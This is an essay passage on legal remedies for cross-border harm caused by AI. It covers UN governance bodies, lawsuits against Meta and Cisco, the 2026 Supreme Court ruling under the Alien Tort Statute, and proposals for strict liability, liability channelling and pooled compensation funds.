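In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Neither entitles affected states to a say before a company releases a model. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but do not tell governments what to do. The dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others exchange views. Kenya can complain there about an American model that harms Kenyans, but the United States does not have to announce a release, share a risk assessment or wait for Kenya's reply. Neither body covers military AI.

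States could still use the UN to make notification practical. The International Law Commission suggested that when information concerns many countries, states might exchange it through an international organisation instead of one by one. A developer's government could send its assessment to such a body, which would pass it on to all other governments. A small country would not have to persuade the United States or China to deal with it separately. This would need a new agreement, and countries with a lot to disclose would have less reason than others to sign it.

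### Suits by foreign victims

Victims of cross-border harm usually cannot rely on the no-harm rule themselves. States brought the Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills cases, and the International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims therefore tend to sue the company in a national court.

In December 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion. A platform's main legal protection in such a case is Section 230, an American law that generally stops courts from treating it as the publisher of its users' posts. The refugees argued that Facebook's design was at fault. If Meta relied on Section 230, they wanted the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which they said gave platforms no such immunity. Article 15 would not help them, because Section 230 also blocks claims by American victims. A chatbot's developer would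 probably find it harder to claim this immunity, since its own model writes the answers.

In the Ethiopian case, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it is an American company and is not registered in Kenya. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the claim by Meareg Amare's son and others, who want Meta to change its ranking software and pay into a fund for victims. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was to blame. Even if the claimants win, they may have trouble collecting money from a company whose assets are mostly in the United States. Still, the decision lets people harmed by AI argue their case in the region where the harm happened.

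Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China, brought the case with the most direct consequences for companies that sell AI to governments. They alleged that the American company Cisco had aided torture and other crimes by developing surveillance technology that let Chinese authorities identify and arrest them. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets US federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law.

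The claimants in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* lost in the U.S. Supreme Court on 23 June 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture. The justices held that this law covers a person who "subjects" somebody to torture, but not a person who helps. They split 6–3 on the first issue and 8–1 on the second, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

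A trial court first dismissed the claim against Cisco in 2014, so the claimants spent another 12 years arguing about whether they could sue. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what they alleged. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision leaves little or no chance of holding American companies liable for complicity in torture, forced labour and genocide.

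The majority's concern about foreign policy was serious, since a lower-court judge had noted that a verdict against Cisco would require finding that Chinese authorities had broken international law. But American law can also regulate an American company's decision to build a system for a foreign police force without judging Chinese officials. Congress could pass a law allowing such suits. Until it does, victims have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence, which raise their own disputes over filing deadlines, evidence and which country's law applies.

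### Strict liability and shared funds

Lawsuits also work badly when several companies in different countries contributed to an injury. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled.

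Tran draws possible solutions from nuclear energy, vaccines, finance and environmental law. One is strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the company was careless. This would especially help foreign victims, because the evidence of carelessness is usually held by a company on another continent. Victims would still have to prove that the system caused the injury, and someone whose hospital suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Strict liability might also make developers pay for misuse that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped.

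Another method, liability channelling, directs all claims to one party. Nuclear law generally makes the plant's operator liable, so victims need not work out which supplier made the faulty part. In the case of the medical chatbot, the local company is easier to sue than the distant American developer but, unlike the developer, may have no money to pay victims. A law could direct claims to the local company and require it to carry insurance.

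A pooled fund could pay victims without deciding exactly who was at fault. If developers with combined revenue of $200 billion a year each paid in 0.1% of their revenue, the fund would receive $200 million a year, enough to pay 2,000 people $100,000 each. But a single attack that caused $10 billion of losses would use up 50 years of contributions, so governments would probably have to guarantee the fund. Tran asks whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines.

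The fund would also have to decide how much to pay for injuries in different countries. If it replaced lost earnings, a family in Nairobi would receive far less than one in London for the same death. A fixed payment for each death would avoid this and spare poor claimants from documenting their income. Developers might become less careful if they all paid into the fund at the same rate, so those whose systems caused more harm should pay more.

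Private insurance works best when insurers can identify the victims and measure the loss quickly. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Yukari's case is similar because she is one identifiable person and the harm was immediate. Slow damage to a country's politics or culture would be much harder to insure, because nobody could list the victims or say when the harm began.

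Rivalry between states is the main political obstacle. If American developers paid into a fund and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would have higher costs, and officials who describe AI as a race would object. Governments may also refuse to share evidence that victims need if it concerns military systems or national infrastructure. Tran thinks a sudden disaster could briefly make cooperation more attractive, as financial crises have done, but does not propose a particular institution because the political barriers are so high.

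A large market such as the European Union could act without a global treaty by requiring every developer that sells AI there to pay into a fund for victims anywhere. American and Chinese companies would pay the same rate as European ones on their European sales, which would remove much of the objection about competition. However, developers that stayed out of Europe would pay nothing, and European legislators would have to explain to voters why the fund should compensate people outside Europe, such as families in Nairobi.
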